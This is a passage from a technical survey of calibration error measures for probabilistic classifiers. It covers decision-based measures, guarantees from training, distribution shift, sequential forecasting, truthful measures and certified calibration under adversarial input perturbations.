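Suppose the forecast chance of rain is 20% on half of all days and 80% on the other half. The user takes an umbrella only when the forecast is 80%, and gets a utility of 1 for the right choice and 0 for the wrong one. If the forecast is calibrated, the average utility is 0.8, and no other way of choosing from the forecast would raise it. If it rains on 60% of the days with a 20% forecast, while the 80% forecasts are still calibrated, the average utility is 0.6. Always taking the umbrella would raise it to 0.7, so the swap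 regret is 0.1.

Lunjia Hu and Yifan Wu introduced the calibration decision loss (CDL) in 2024. It is the largest swap regret that any user can have who takes each score at face value and picks the best action for that probability. The maximum covers every set of actions and every utility between 0 and 1, so a small CDL protects all such users at once. It is zero only for a perfectly calibrated model, and in general

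ECE² ≤ CDL ≤ 2 × ECE.

An ECE of 5% therefore means a CDL between 0.25% and 10%.

The cutoff error also limits swap regret, which is at most a constant times the cutoff error times the number of actions. This bound may be fine for a choice between treating and not treating, but it is of little use for a choice among hundreds of doses.

### Why no measure can do both for users who trust each score

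Bairaktari and colleagues show that no error measure can both be tested and protect everyone who takes scores at face value. Suppose a user reports a number a between 0 and 1 and receives a utility of 1 − (a − Y)². A user who takes the score p at face value will report p.

Suppose a perfectly calibrated model has scores spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3, and we draw a sample from it. All the scores in the sample are different, so we can replace each report with the outcome of that one case, which raises the utility to 1. The gain is (p − Y)², which is at least 1/9 because p is at least 1/3 from both 0 and 1. If we treat the sample as a population of its own, the user's swap regret in it is therefore at least 1/9.

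A measure that protects this user must therefore be at least 1/9 on the sample, however large the sample is. But a testable measure should approach zero as the sample from a calibrated model grows, so no measure can both protect this user and be testable.

This version assumes that the auditor estimates the measure by computing it on the sample. Other estimators don't help. The measure must also be at least 1/9 on a very long list of cases drawn from the calibrated population. As in the earlier argument about a billion patients, the auditor can't tell from a small sample whether it came from the list or from the population.

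### Acting on rounded scores

Cutoff calibration error avoids this conflict by limiting the alternatives it compares with the user's decisions. Bairaktari and colleagues keep all the alternatives and change how the user responds to a score. The user randomly rounds the score up or down to a multiple of 1/m, with probabilities chosen so that the average rounded score equals the original score, and then acts as though the rounded score were the true probability. With m = 10, a score of 73% becomes 70% with probability 0.7 and 80% with probability 0.3.

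Randomized rounding to multiples of 1/4 changes the infected patients' score of 74% to 75% with probability 0.96 and to 50% otherwise. It changes the healthy patients' score of 76% to 75% with probability 0.96 and to 100% otherwise. The doctor now treats almost everyone, and the swap regret falls from 0.375 to 0.015. But the average loss falls only to 0.195, because rounding has removed most of the information needed for perfect decisions. A doctor with low swap regret can still make poor decisions, as long as they couldn't do much better by consistently replacing one action with another.

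The swap regret of such a user is at most twice the ordinary binned error computed on rounded scores. The error in estimating this binned error is of order n^(−1/3), because setting m to about n^(1/3) balances sampling noise of about √(m/n) against a rounding error of about 1/m.

The new measure, the soft-binned calibration decision loss (SCDL), improves on this by counting only errors that could change a decision. Let π_j be the share of cases with a rounded score of j/m, and q_j the frequency of the event among them. For a given m, the measure is the maximum over i of

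Σ_{j ≤ i} π_j (q_j − (i+1)/m)₊ + Σ_{j > i} π_j (i/m − q_j)₊,

where (x)₊ is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. Each i represents a user whose threshold lies between i/m and (i+1)/m. The first sum covers cases with scores below the threshold, and they count only if their true frequency is above it. The second sum does the same for cases above the threshold.

For a calibrated model, the noise in each frequency is about √(m/n). It can push a frequency across the threshold only if the score is within about √(m/n) of the threshold, as a fraction √(m/n) of the values are. The total noise is therefore about √(m/n) × √(m/n) = m/n. This matches the rounding error of 1/m when m is about √n, which makes both about 1/√n. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the error with 10,000 cases is about 0.01, compared with 0.046 for the binned error.

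For miscalibrated models the noise is larger, so m has to adapt. The final measure computes the expression for m = 2, 4, 8 and so on, takes the larger of each result and 1/m, and keeps the smallest value. Bairaktari and colleagues prove that the estimation error is of order 1/√n for every distribution, up to a logarithmic factor, and that no measure with this kind of protection can have a better rate than 1/√n.

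A user who rounds predictions to multiples of 1/m has a swap regret of at most 2 × SCDL + 2/m, where m depends on the SCDL. If the SCDL is 0.03, m is 64 and the bound is about 0.091. But the theorem about estimating the SCDL contains unspecified constants, so a hospital can't yet use an audit to calculate a numerical bound on it.

Bairaktari and colleagues ran their experiments on simulated data with a single input, using a set-up from Rossellini and colleagues. They fitted logistic regression to 500 cases whose true frequency mixes a straight line with a parabola. In three of four settings, the new measure had the lowest standard deviation of the four measures compared, partly because its values are smaller. In the setting with an equal mix, it averaged 0.036 with a standard deviation of 0.006, while the binned error averaged 0.117 with a standard deviation of 0.015. The binned error therefore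 varied less relative to its average.

They then compared each measure with the swap regret of a user with a 35% threshold. For the fitted model, every measure except the smooth calibration error tracked the regret closely. When they reversed the model by replacing each score p with 1 − p, the ECE still tracked the regret closely and the new measure tracked it moderately well, but the cutoff error no longer did. The users in this test didn't round their scores, which puts the new measure at a disadvantage. A reversed model is an extreme case, though, and a hospital would probably notice that the patients with high risk scores were the healthy ones.

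### The ranking measure

The rankECE of Chatterjee and Barber, which multiplies the errors of cases with neighbouring scores, also limits the loss from decisions. Consider rules that come from adjusting the scores with a function made of at most M rising or falling pieces. Switching from the face-value rule to the best of these saves at most

√(rankECE + 8(M + 1)/n).

With M = 1 this covers the monotone rules, and larger values allow rules like the umbrella rule above. With 10,000 cases and M = 1, the second term alone is 4 percentage points. If both estimates are zero, adding the margin for sampling noise at 95% confidence gives a bound of about 18 points, compared with 45 points from the cutoff error for the same rules. The cutoff bound shrinks faster as the number of cases grows and becomes the tighter of the two at about 440,000 cases.

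Chatterjee and Barber don't discuss continuity, but the example of the infected patients shows that rankECE isn't continuous. Suppose all scores lie in a tiny interval around 75%. If their order is unrelated to infection, the products of neighbours' errors average about zero. If we rearrange the scores within the interval so that the infected patients come first, no score moves by more than the interval's width, but almost every pair of neighbours now has the same outcome, and the products average 0.75 × 0.25² + 0.25 × 0.75², or about 0.19.

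A hospital that needs a numerical certificate is still better off auditing the ECE of a model with few distinct output values. The measures also agree more closely for such models. Rossellini and colleagues prove that if the output values are at least 0.1 apart, the ECE is at most 11 times the distance from calibration.

| Measure | Estimation error without assumptions | Whom a small value protects | Continuous? |
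|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | Does not shrink for continuous scores | Everyone who takes scores at face value | No |
| Calibration decision loss | Does not shrink for continuous scores | Everyone who takes scores at face value | No |
| Distance from calibration | Known only to within a quadratic factor | Nobody with a hard threshold | Yes |
| Smooth calibration error | n^(−1/2) | Users who add noise, by its square root | Yes |
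| Cutoff calibration error | n^(−1/2) | Users with thresholds, against monotone rules | No |
| Binned error, with bins chosen for n | n^(−1/3) | Users who act on binned scores | No |
| Soft-binned calibration decision loss | n^(−1/2), up to logarithms | Users who act on rounded scores | Yes |
| rankECE (a squared error) | n^(−1/2) | Users with thresholds, against rules with few reversals | No |

### What training alone guarantees

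All the guarantees so far come from recalibration or an audit. Training can also lead to a small calibration error, but the known results concern the smooth calibration error. They rest on a theorem that Błasiok, Gopalan, Hu and Preetum Nakkiran proved in 2023. Suppose we adjust each score p to p + h(p), where h lies between −1 and 1 and changes no faster than p does. Let the gap be the largest reduction in the Brier score that any such adjustment achieves. Then

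smCE² ≤ gap ≤ 2 × smCE.

Both inequalities follow from expanding the square. An adjustment h lowers the Brier score by 2E[h(f(X))(Y − f(X))] − E[h(f(X))²], and the first term is at most 2 × smCE. For the other inequality, let s be the smooth calibration error, let w be the function that attains it, and set h = s × w. This adjustment lowers the Brier score by at least 2s² − s² = s². So if no gradual adjustment can lower the Brier score by more than 0.0001, the smooth calibration error is at most 1%.

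A similar theorem holds for cross-entropy, the proper loss that most classifiers minimize in training, with adjustments to the logits instead of the probabilities. This may explain why some networks are well calibrated without recalibration. If a network had a large smooth calibration error, a simple adjustment to its logits would lower the loss, and training might well have made that improvement already.

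The 2023 paper makes this precise for a model that minimizes the squared loss plus λ times a measure of the model's complexity. An adjustment that adds at most 1 to the complexity can't lower the best model's loss by more than λ, because the adjusted model would then have a lower total of loss and penalty. The gap is therefore at most λ, and the smooth calibration error is at most √λ. But the theorem uses the loss over the whole population, and developers can minimize only the loss on their training data, where a large network's overconfidence doesn't show. The theorem's condition doesn't hold when temperature scaling, which is a simple adjustment, greatly lowers a network's loss on new data.

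Fujisawa and Futami (2025), in *L2-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error*, extend the argument to training data. They consider models that minimize the average squared loss on n training cases plus λ times the squared norm of the model, a number that is larger for functions that vary more. If training stops within e of the lowest possible value, the smooth calibration error on the training data is at most √(λ + e). For new cases, they add two terms:

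smCE ≤ √(λ + e) + 6R + √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)),

with probability at least 1 − δ. R is the Rademacher complexity of the set of models, which measures how well they can fit random labels. A smaller λ reduces the first term but allows more complicated models, which increases R.

The theorem assumes that adjusting any model in the set gives another model in the set. Fujisawa and Futami prove that this assumption holds for functions built from the Laplace kernel when there is only one input. That covers recalibration, where the input is a single score. The assumption fails for the Laplace kernel with two or more inputs and for the Gaussian kernel with any number of inputs. Fujisawa and Futami give another bound for these cases, but it shrinks more slowly as the amount of data grows.

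Even in the favourable case, a tight bound needs many cases. For the one-input Laplace kernel with a norm of at most 1, the complexity term is 30/√n, or 0.30 with 10,000 cases. Reducing it to 0.01 would take 9 million cases. Deep networks are further from meeting the theorem's conditions. They have thousands of inputs, and nobody can compute how far training stopped from the lowest possible loss. Training usually penalises the network's weights rather than the norm of the function it computes. A network large enough to fit random labels has such a high Rademacher complexity that the bound is useless.

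The guarantee also doesn't protect a doctor who uses a threshold, because it limits only how much gradual adjustments can help. With scores of 74% for the infected patients and 76% for the healthy ones, the Brier score is about 0.195, and no gradual adjustment can lower it by more than 0.018. Replacing 74% with 100% and 76% with 0%, however, would lower it to zero.

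## When deployment data differ from the data used for the check

Almost every certificate described so far assumes that the audit cases and the model's future patients are drawn independently from the same distribution. An audit of last year's patients therefore gives no bound for next year's patients if the hospital opens a screening programme in between.

### A change in prevalence

Suppose a specialist clinic has a model with three possible outputs, and half of the clinic's patients have a disease. The clinic then uses the model for screening, where only 10% of people have the disease. Ill people get each score in the same proportion as before, and so do healthy people. The table shows the results per 1,000 people.

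| Output | Clinic: ill | Clinic: healthy | Clinic: frequency | Screening: ill | Screening: healthy | Screening: frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40 | 360 | 10% | 8 | 648 | 1.2% |
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 50% | 20 | 180 | 10% |
| 90% | 360 | 40 | 90% | 72 | 72 | 50% |

The model is perfectly calibrated in the clinic, but its ECE in screening is 19.5%. It ranks ill people above healthy ones exactly as well in screening as in the clinic, so checking its ranking would not reveal the miscalibration.

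If only the prevalence has changed, Bayes' rule gives the correction. The odds of disease in the population fell from 1 to 1/9, so the odds of disease at each score also fell by a factor of 9. An output of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, which become 1 to 1, or 50%. The clinic has to know the new prevalence to make this correction. It also has to assume that the model's inputs for ill people have the same distribution in both settings, which is doubtful if screening finds the disease at an earlier stage.

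### Covariate shift and weighted binning

Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the relation between input and outcome does not. For example, a hospital may start to see older patients, while the risk for a patient with a given age and scan stays the same. A model that output the true risk given all its inputs would remain calibrated. Most calibrated models give the same score to patients with different risks. The new mix of patients changes the average risk at that score, so the score is no longer calibrated.

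Suppose a bin contains 400 younger patients, of whom 40 are ill, and 200 older patients, of whom 80 are ill. Histogram binning outputs 120/600, or 20%. At a new hospital, the illness rate in each age group is the same, but two thirds of the patients in the bin are older instead of one third, so the true frequency of illness in the bin is 30%.

Gupta and colleagues correct for this by giving each recalibration case a weight w(X), the density of its inputs in the new population divided by their density in the old one. The output for a bin becomes

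Σ w(X)Y / Σ w(X),

where the sums run over the recalibration cases in the bin. Older patients are twice as common as before, so their weight is 2, and younger patients are half as common, so theirs is 1/2. The weighted frequency is (0.5 × 40 + 2 × 80)/(0.5 × 400 + 2 × 200) = 180/600, or 30%, as it should be.

If the weights are known and lie between L and U, with L above zero, then with probability at least 1 − α every bin's output is within

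c (U/L)² √(B ln(6B/α) / (2n))

of the true frequency in the new population. Here c is a fixed constant, B the number of bins and n the number of recalibration cases. Without a shift, L and U are both 1. With L = 1/2 and U = 2, U/L is 4 and the bound is 16 times as large. Since the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, keeping the same margin takes 16², or 256, times as much data.

The factor (U/L)² is a worst case and comes partly from the method of proof. Gupta and colleagues give another bound without it, for a hospital that also knows how common each bin is in both populations. In the example with older patients, the weighted frequency from the 600 cases is about as precise as a plain average over 355 patients from the new hospital.

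Hospitals rarely know the weights, but they can estimate them from unlabelled cases from both populations. The guarantee is much weaker with estimated weights. If they converge to the true weights everywhere, the calibration error approaches zero as the data grow, but the theorem gives no error margin for any particular amount of data. Convergence also requires assumptions about the two populations. If the new hospital has a kind of patient that the old one never had, no weighting can make up for the missing cases.

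In a simulation by Gupta and colleagues, a classifier had a binned ECE of 2.3% on the shifted data. Recalibration that ignored the shift raised it to 4.7%, and recalibration with estimated weights lowered it to 1.7%. The true weights in this simulation come arbitrarily close to zero, so the theorem for known weights wouldn't apply even if the true weights had been used.

Weighting also fails if the relation between input and outcome changes, for instance because a new virus strain makes the same symptoms more dangerous. The hospital needs new labels to detect such a change, because the scans and scores could look the same whether the risk had doubled or stayed constant. A method that uses only scans and scores would then give the same answer in both cases.

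### How real networks behave under shift

In 2019, Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues published a large comparison of methods under dataset shift. They found that temperature scaling works well on data like the recalibration data but often fails under even a moderate shift, as Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues recount in *Beyond Accuracy* (2026). Ensembles, which average the probabilities of several separately trained networks, stayed calibrated across shifts, according to the summary in *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026). Newer measurements support the temperature scaling result but are mixed on ensembles.

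Many of these measurements use CIFAR-100-C and ImageNet-C, versions of the test images with noise, blur, weather effects or digital artefacts added at five levels of severity. *Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026) reports that every method's calibration error on CIFAR-100-C rose steadily with severity. Temperature scaling and isotonic regression often still improved on the original network, but they did much worse under heavy noise.

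Hekler and colleagues found that recalibration helped recent image models at the two mildest levels of image damage but sometimes increased their calibration error under severe shifts. This is likely because many of these models are underconfident on clean images, so recalibration raises their confidence. On damaged images their accuracy falls, and the higher confidence is no longer justified.

*Controllable Diversity in Normalization-Based Implicit Ensembles via Softmax-Temperature Modulation* (2026) reports mixed results for ensembles. With pretrained vision transformers on ImageNet-C, a single network's calibration error rose from 4% to 10% as image damage increased, while an ensemble's stayed at about 1% to 2%. But with networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-100, the ensemble's error on damaged images exceeded 16%.

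Results on artificially damaged images may not carry over to hospitals. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks with real shifts, including new mammography scanners, different staining of tissue samples and chest X-rays from another hospital. Ensembles were better calibrated under shift than single models, whichever recalibration method they used. Networks that started from large pretrained models were also better calibrated than networks trained from scratch.

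For single models, adding unrelated images to the recalibration data worked best. Roschewitz and colleagues used photographs of textures, about a tenth as many as the ordinary recalibration images, and labelled each as equally likely to belong to any class. This presumably works by making the model less confident in general, which would also explain why it often made calibration worse on unshifted data. It also tended to hurt ensembles. For ensembles, applying ordinary temperature scaling to each network before averaging worked best.

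Lehmann and colleagues had less success with satellite and aerial images. They tested 16 pretrained networks, kept their weights fixed and trained a small classifier on top of each. On two collections of colour images, the average calibration error was 2.3% for networks pretrained on satellite or aerial images and 2.4% for general-purpose networks. Under heavy simulated cloud, the errors rose to 44% for the satellite and aerial networks and 25% for the general-purpose ones. Neither temperature scaling nor ensembles could counteract this increase. Ensembles may have helped less here because their members shared the same fixed network and so probably made similar mistakes.

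A third remedy, a Gaussian-process classifier, roughly halved the error under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images. At the highest cloud level, average accuracy fell to 15%, yet the models remained so confident that a rule for sending doubtful images to a person would have sent almost none.

A good result under one shift is therefore weak evidence of a good result under another. None of these methods provides a bound on the error under an unmeasured shift.

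### Forecasting without a distribution

Sequential calibration drops the assumption of a distribution altogether. In each of T rounds, a forecaster states a probability p_t while an adversary chooses the outcome y_t, which is 0 or 1. Both then see what the other did. The adversary may know the forecaster's method and all past forecasts, but not the current one. The cumulative ECE is

Σ_p | Σ_{t: p_t = p} (y_t − p) |,

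where the outer sum runs over all the values that the forecaster used. Dividing it by T gives the ECE of the record.

The adversary can always make a forecaster who doesn't randomize fail, by working out the next forecast in advance and choosing outcome 1 if it is below 50% and 0 otherwise. For each forecast value used, the observed frequency of 1s then differs from the forecast by at least 50 percentage points, so the cumulative ECE over T rounds is at least T/2.

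Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that a randomizing forecaster can make the ECE approach zero on any sequence. A method Foster published in 1999 shows why randomizing helps. The forecaster predicts only values on a grid, such as multiples of 10%, and keeps a running total of y − p for each value. If any total is exactly zero, the forecaster uses that value. Otherwise, because the total at 0% can't be negative and the total at 100% can't be positive, some value must have a positive total while the next value up has a negative one.

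Suppose the total is 3 at 60% and −6 at 70%. To keep the sum of the squared totals small, the forecaster says 60% with probability 2/3 and 70% with probability 1/3. The sum then rises by an average of 0.5 if it rains and 0.8 if it doesn't, so the adversary gains little from either choice. If the forecaster always said 70%, a dry day would raise the sum by 8.9. A finer grid keeps the average increase small even when the totals are large.

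The classical rate for the cumulative ECE over T rounds is T^(2/3). *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$* (Dai and Fishelson, 2026) outlines an argument by Sergiu Hart that explains this rate. In its first step, the forecaster knows the adversary's probability for the next outcome and predicts it rounded to the nearest multiple of 1/m. Rounding adds at most T/(2m) to the cumulative ECE. Chance variation in the outcomes adds about √(mT)/2, because the outcomes are spread over about m different predictions. The two terms are equal when m = T^(1/3), and their sum is then T^(2/3). For a million rounds, m is 100 and each term is 5,000, so the ECE is at most about 1%.

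The forecaster doesn't know the adversary's probabilities. But the minimax theorem implies that if the forecaster has a good reply to every randomized strategy of the adversary, it also has a single randomized strategy that does as well against all of them. So the forecaster can be calibrated in this sense without any knowledge of the weather or anything else.

Nobody improved on the exponent 2/3 for more than two decades, until Dagan and colleagues lowered it by an unspecified amount in 2025. They used a game in which one player points to empty cells on a board and the other writes a plus or minus sign in each, erasing some earlier signs. The fewer signs the second player can leave on the board, the smaller the calibration error a forecaster can guarantee. Dai and Fishelson used a better strategy for this game to obtain the first explicit exponent below 2/3, about 0.66294. Their proof doesn't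 give an efficient algorithm, but *Efficient Sequential Calibration with $O(T^{2/3-\epsilon})$ Error Bound* (2026) describes one with an unspecified exponent below 2/3.

Qiao and Valiant proved in 2021 that no forecaster can guarantee an exponent below 0.528, and Dagan and colleagues raised this bound to 0.54389. Ignoring constants, the best guaranteed ECE over a million rounds is therefore between 0.18% and 0.95%.

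The question is settled for the distance from calibration and the smooth calibration error. Qiao and Zheng (2024) showed in *On the Distance from Calibration in Sequential Prediction* that a forecaster can keep the cumulative distance to order √T over T rounds. Later work found a forecaster that doesn't randomize and keeps the distance below 2√T + 1. Over 10,000 rounds, that is an average of less than about 2 percentage points per round.

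Qiao and Zheng found that a forecaster facing fair coin flips can do far better than √T by adjusting later forecasts slightly to cancel earlier errors. Fair coin flips therefore can't show that √T is the best possible, even though the number of heads typically misses T/2 by about that much. In *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration*, Ji and Gu (2026) constructed an adversary that prevents this canceling. It makes 1s more likely when there have already been more 1s than forecast, so a forecaster who tries to cancel the excess makes new errors. If the excess or shortfall ever reaches √T/3, the adversary repeats the same outcome until the end so that the gap can't shrink. Against this adversary, every forecaster has an expected smooth calibration error of at least (9/155)√T.

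These guarantees hold whatever the patients' outcomes are, but they apply to the whole record, not to the next patient. In this protocol, the forecaster also learns each outcome before making the next forecast. A forecaster can meet the guarantee without looking at any scans, so the forecasts may have no sharpness.

### Measures that reward misreporting

A forecaster who knows the true probabilities can often get a lower calibration error by reporting different ones, as in the shading trick.

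*Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with three equal blocks of rounds. The first block is fair coin flips, the second is all 0s and the third is all 1s, and the forecaster knows the pattern. Suppose each block has 100 rounds and the coin comes up 1 on 54 flips. An honest forecaster, who says 50% for every flip, has an ECE of 4/300, or 1.3%. A dishonest one also says 50% on eight rounds of the second block, where the outcome is certain to be 0. The outcome is then 1 on 54 of the 108 rounds with a 50% forecast, so the ECE is zero.

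Misreporting can also lower the measured error when all the forecasts are made at once. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) gives an example with the same scores as in the argument about swap regret, spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. If these are the true probabilities, an honest forecaster has an ECE of at least 1/3 on a sample, but one who always says 50% has an ECE close to zero. For all the calibration measures known before that paper, replacing every forecast with the average forecast never raises the measured error, whatever the outcomes. A vendor whose contract depends on such a measure therefore has a reason to make the model less informative.

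A measure is truthful if reporting the true probabilities minimizes its expected value. Proper losses such as the Brier score are truthful, but they don't measure calibration alone. Hartline and colleagues propose the averaged two-bin calibration error (ATB). For each boundary b between 0 and 1, it splits the forecasts into two bins, sums the errors f(X) − Y in each bin, and divides the total of the two squared sums by T². The ATB is the average of the results over all b.

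To see why it is truthful, let r be the reported probability and p the true one. For independent outcomes, the expected squared sum in a bin is

(Σ (r − p))² + Σ p(1 − p).

The second term comes from chance. Its total over both bins is the same however the forecasts divide the cases, so the forecaster can't influence it. The first term is zero for honest reports. The usual squared binned error divides each squared sum by the size of its bin, so chance variation counts for less when the cases fall into a few large bins, which rewards constant forecasts. About 1/ε² cases are enough to estimate the ATB to within ε, and the ATB is small exactly when the smooth calibration error is small.

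In sequential forecasting, Gokul and colleagues prove that no measure can be perfectly truthful and also reliably separate calibrated from miscalibrated forecasts. Suppose n fair coin flips all happen to come up 0, and the next n outcomes are certain to be 1. An honest record contains n forecasts of 50% that all look too high. A forecaster who keeps saying 50% to the end has a perfect record, and a measure that detects miscalibration will usually prefer it. (The proof for measures that depend on the order of the rounds is more involved.)

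But such histories are extremely rare, so the advantage can be tiny. Gokul and colleagues take a measure such as the smooth calibration error, subtract an allowance for chance and add a small multiple of the Brier score. The expected error of honest reports is then at most the lowest achievable expected error multiplied by a factor slightly above 1, which approaches 1 almost exponentially fast as T grows.

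### Monitoring when outcomes arrive late

Since a shift can invalidate an earlier check, a hospital has to keep checking its model. If it computes a new 95% interval every week, the chance that at least one is wrong grows with each new interval. Gupta and colleagues give a margin for binned models that holds at all sample sizes at once, so the hospital can check after every case. This margin is wider than one for a single check. With ten bins and α = 0.1, it is about 18.6 percentage points rather than 7.1 for a bin with 1,000 cases and an observed frequency of 50%.

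This margin assumes that the cases are independent draws from one distribution. If a bin's output falls outside its interval, the model was miscalibrated from the start, the population has changed, or the result is a false alarm, which has a 10% chance of occurring. The absence of an alarm is much weaker evidence, because old cases can hide a recent change. If the true frequency in a bin rises from 10% to 15% after 10,000 cases, the overall average is only about 10.5% after another 1,000. A separate check of recent cases would react faster, but its margin would be wider because it uses fewer cases.

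A hospital can't check predictions against outcomes until the labels arrive. If it sees 200 patients a week and needs six months to establish who has cancer, it will have acted on about 5,200 predictions before it has complete results for the first week after a change. Checking only the labels that have arrived can mislead. Suppose a biopsy confirms cancer within a month, but ruling it out takes six. All the labels from last month's patients are then positive, and the model appears to underestimate their risk. The hospital should wait until it knows the outcome for every patient from a given period. It also needs outcomes for patients whom doctors chose not to test, since they may have had a lower risk than others with the same score.

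The resulting certificate applies to a specific period, such as "with 95% confidence, the ECE was at most 3% for patients who arrived between January and March." To extend it to today's patients, the hospital has to assume a limit on how much has changed. Let d be the largest difference between the old and new probabilities of any event defined by scores and outcomes. In the betting picture used earlier for the smooth calibration error, the ECE is the largest average profit when any stakes between −1 and 1 are allowed. The profit on each bet also lies between −1 and 1, so the ECE can have risen by at most 2d. If d is at most 1%, the 3% bound becomes 5% for today's patients. Without recent outcomes, the hospital may be able to detect a large d from recent scores, but it can't confirm that d is small.

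## Bounds on calibration when inputs are perturbed

The bound of 2d is of little use if someone can alter every image. A change too small to see can shift every patient's score, so d may be close to 1 even though the patients are the same.

Neural networks are sensitive to such perturbations, and most certificates developed against them guarantee that no perturbation up to a stated size changes the predicted class of a given input. Such a certificate puts almost no limit on the calibration error. Suppose a two-class model makes predictions for 1,000 patients with 95% confidence and is correct for 950 of them. If a perturbation lowers every confidence to 55%, no label changes and accuracy stays at 95%, but the calibration error rises from 0 to 40 percentage points.

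Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, showed that this can happen to real networks. They changed each pixel value in ImageNet photographs by at most 2 of 255 brightness levels, without changing any predicted label, and the binned error of a ResNet50 rose from 3.7% to 47.2%. The error of a ResNet50 trained to resist perturbations started higher, at 9.0%, but rose only to 13.5%. *Calibration Attacks* (2024) reports that both convolutional and attention-based networks are vulnerable in this way.

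Emde and colleagues give the example of a lender that prices loans by the predicted risk of default. An attacker could make the lender underestimate its risks, or could make the calibration error jump so that the lender takes a sound model offline.

### Confidence ranges from randomized smoothing

Their certificate builds on randomized smoothing, which replaces a network with its average behaviour on noisy copies of the image. In the standard version, the network classifies each copy, and the most common class becomes the prediction. A slightly perturbed image has almost the same noisy copies as the original, so the share of copies assigned to each class can change only a little. If the most common class has a share v above one half, no perturbation shorter than σΦ⁻¹(v) changes the prediction, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of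 the standard normal distribution. The length of a perturbation is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes. If v is 95%, the prediction is stable up to a length of 1.64σ.

Voting discards the confidence. As Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) point out in *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing*, a copy that gives the winning class 51% counts as much as one that gives it 99%. They average the scores instead. If the average is p, a perturbation of length at most R leaves it between

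Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − R/σ) and Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + R/σ).

The limits come from the most sensitive network with that average, which outputs 1 on one side of a flat boundary and 0 on the other. Moving the image a distance R towards the boundary moves all its noisy copies by R, and the formula gives the share that stays on the side where the output is 1. For p = 90% and R = σ/2, the range is 78% to 96%.

This range can be much too wide. If every noisy copy gets a score of 55%, the formula gives a range of 35% to 73%, because the range must also hold when copies score 0 or 1. Kumar, Levine and colleagues therefore calculate a second range from the whole distribution of scores. In this example, it would be about 54% to 56% with 100,000 copies.

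### The worst Brier score

Let c be 1 if a predicted label is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and let l and u be the lower and upper ends of the range for its confidence z. The label certificate guarantees that c stays fixed, so the squared error (c − z)² is largest at z = l for a correct label and at z = u for a wrong one. Averaging these maximum errors gives the worst Brier score that the ranges allow. Here are three cases with R = σ/2.

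| Label | Confidence | Range | Squared error | Worst squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 90% | 78% to 96% | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Correct | 80% | 63% to 91% | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Wrong | 70% | 51% to 85% | 0.49 | 0.72 |

The Brier score is 0.18 without perturbation and provably at most 0.30 with it if the ranges are valid. Emde and colleagues estimated each range from 100,000 noisy copies at 99.9% confidence, so we can expect at most about one invalid range among 500 images, which would change the average by no more than 0.002.

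The Brier score is never smaller than the squared calibration error, so it also bounds the calibration error, but very loosely. Here the bound on the root-mean-square calibration error would be √0.30, or about 55%.

### The worst binned error

The binned error is harder to maximize because errors of opposite sign cancel within a bin. An attacker may therefore increase it by moving a case to another bin, even if that reduces the case's own error. With three equal-width bins, the same three cases give the following results.

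| Confidence of the three cases | Binned error |
|---|---|
| 90%, 80%, 70% (no perturbation) | 13% |
| 78%, 63%, 85% (worst Brier score) | 33% |
| 96%, 63%, 85% | 39% |
| 78%, 66.7%, 66.6% | 41% |

In the last row, the wrong prediction has lower confidence than it started with. But it is now alone in the middle bin, so nothing cancels its error.

Emde and colleagues write this as an optimization problem. They maximize the binned error, with the constraint that each case goes into one bin and has a confidence within both that bin and the case's certified range. Thousands of cases can be assigned to bins in too many ways to check them all, so they use a numerical method that gradually improves a trial solution.

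The result is a lower bound on the worst case, whereas a certificate needs an upper bound. Each permitted assignment gives an error that can occur, but another assignment may give a larger one. In the third row of the table, for example, moving any single case to another bin lowers the error, even if we then readjust all the scores, so a method that moved one case at a time would stop at 39% and miss the 41%. In the experiments, a rival approximation gave results up to about 20 points lower. When comparing trained networks, Emde and colleagues reported the largest result from 16 runs with different settings, which they call an approximate certified calibration error.

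With fixed bins, the largest possible calibration error can be computed exactly. If we first choose, for each bin, whether its scores will be too high or too low overall, we can then place each case wherever it adds most to the total, regardless of the other cases. With 15 bins there are 2¹⁵ = 32,768 ways to choose, and the largest total among them is the exact maximum. A computer can check them all for thousands of cases. This method doesn't work for equal-count bins, because their boundaries depend on all the scores.

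The estimates are already high. These are the results for one heavily smoothed ImageNet network, tested on 500 images.

| Length of perturbation | 0.05 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images with a correct, certified label | 43% | 39% | 36% | 29% | 22% |
| Estimated worst binned error | 13% | 33% | 38% | 57% | 81% |

Each error in the table covers only images whose label could be certified at that length. The perturbations that raised the ResNet50's error to 47% can have a length of about 3, since a typical input of 224 × 224 pixels has about 150,000 colour values and each may change by 2/255. Only the last column covers changes of that size. Emde and colleagues also trained networks to lower the worst-case error. At length 1, this reduced the estimate from 56% to 47% on CIFAR-10, but the gains on ImageNet were only one or two percentage points.

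### CalCErt

Smoothing requires a hospital to replace its network with the smoothed version. Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026), in *CalCErt*, propose a bound for an existing network. For each bin, they bound the gap between accuracy and mean confidence under any perturbation of length at most R by

measured gap + √(ln(2/α)/(2m)) + LR.

The first term is the gap on unperturbed validation images. The second is a margin for sampling error, where m is the number of cases in the bin and α is 0.05. In the third, L is supposed to be the most that the confidence of any case in the bin can change per unit of perturbation. They set L to the largest gradient among the cases, the rate at which confidence changes for a very small perturbation. They leave out cases so close to the edge of a bin that a perturbation might push them across it.

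With a measured gap of 5%, 200 cases, L = 1 and R = 0.1, the three terms are 5, 9.6 and 10 percentage points, so the bound is 24.6%.

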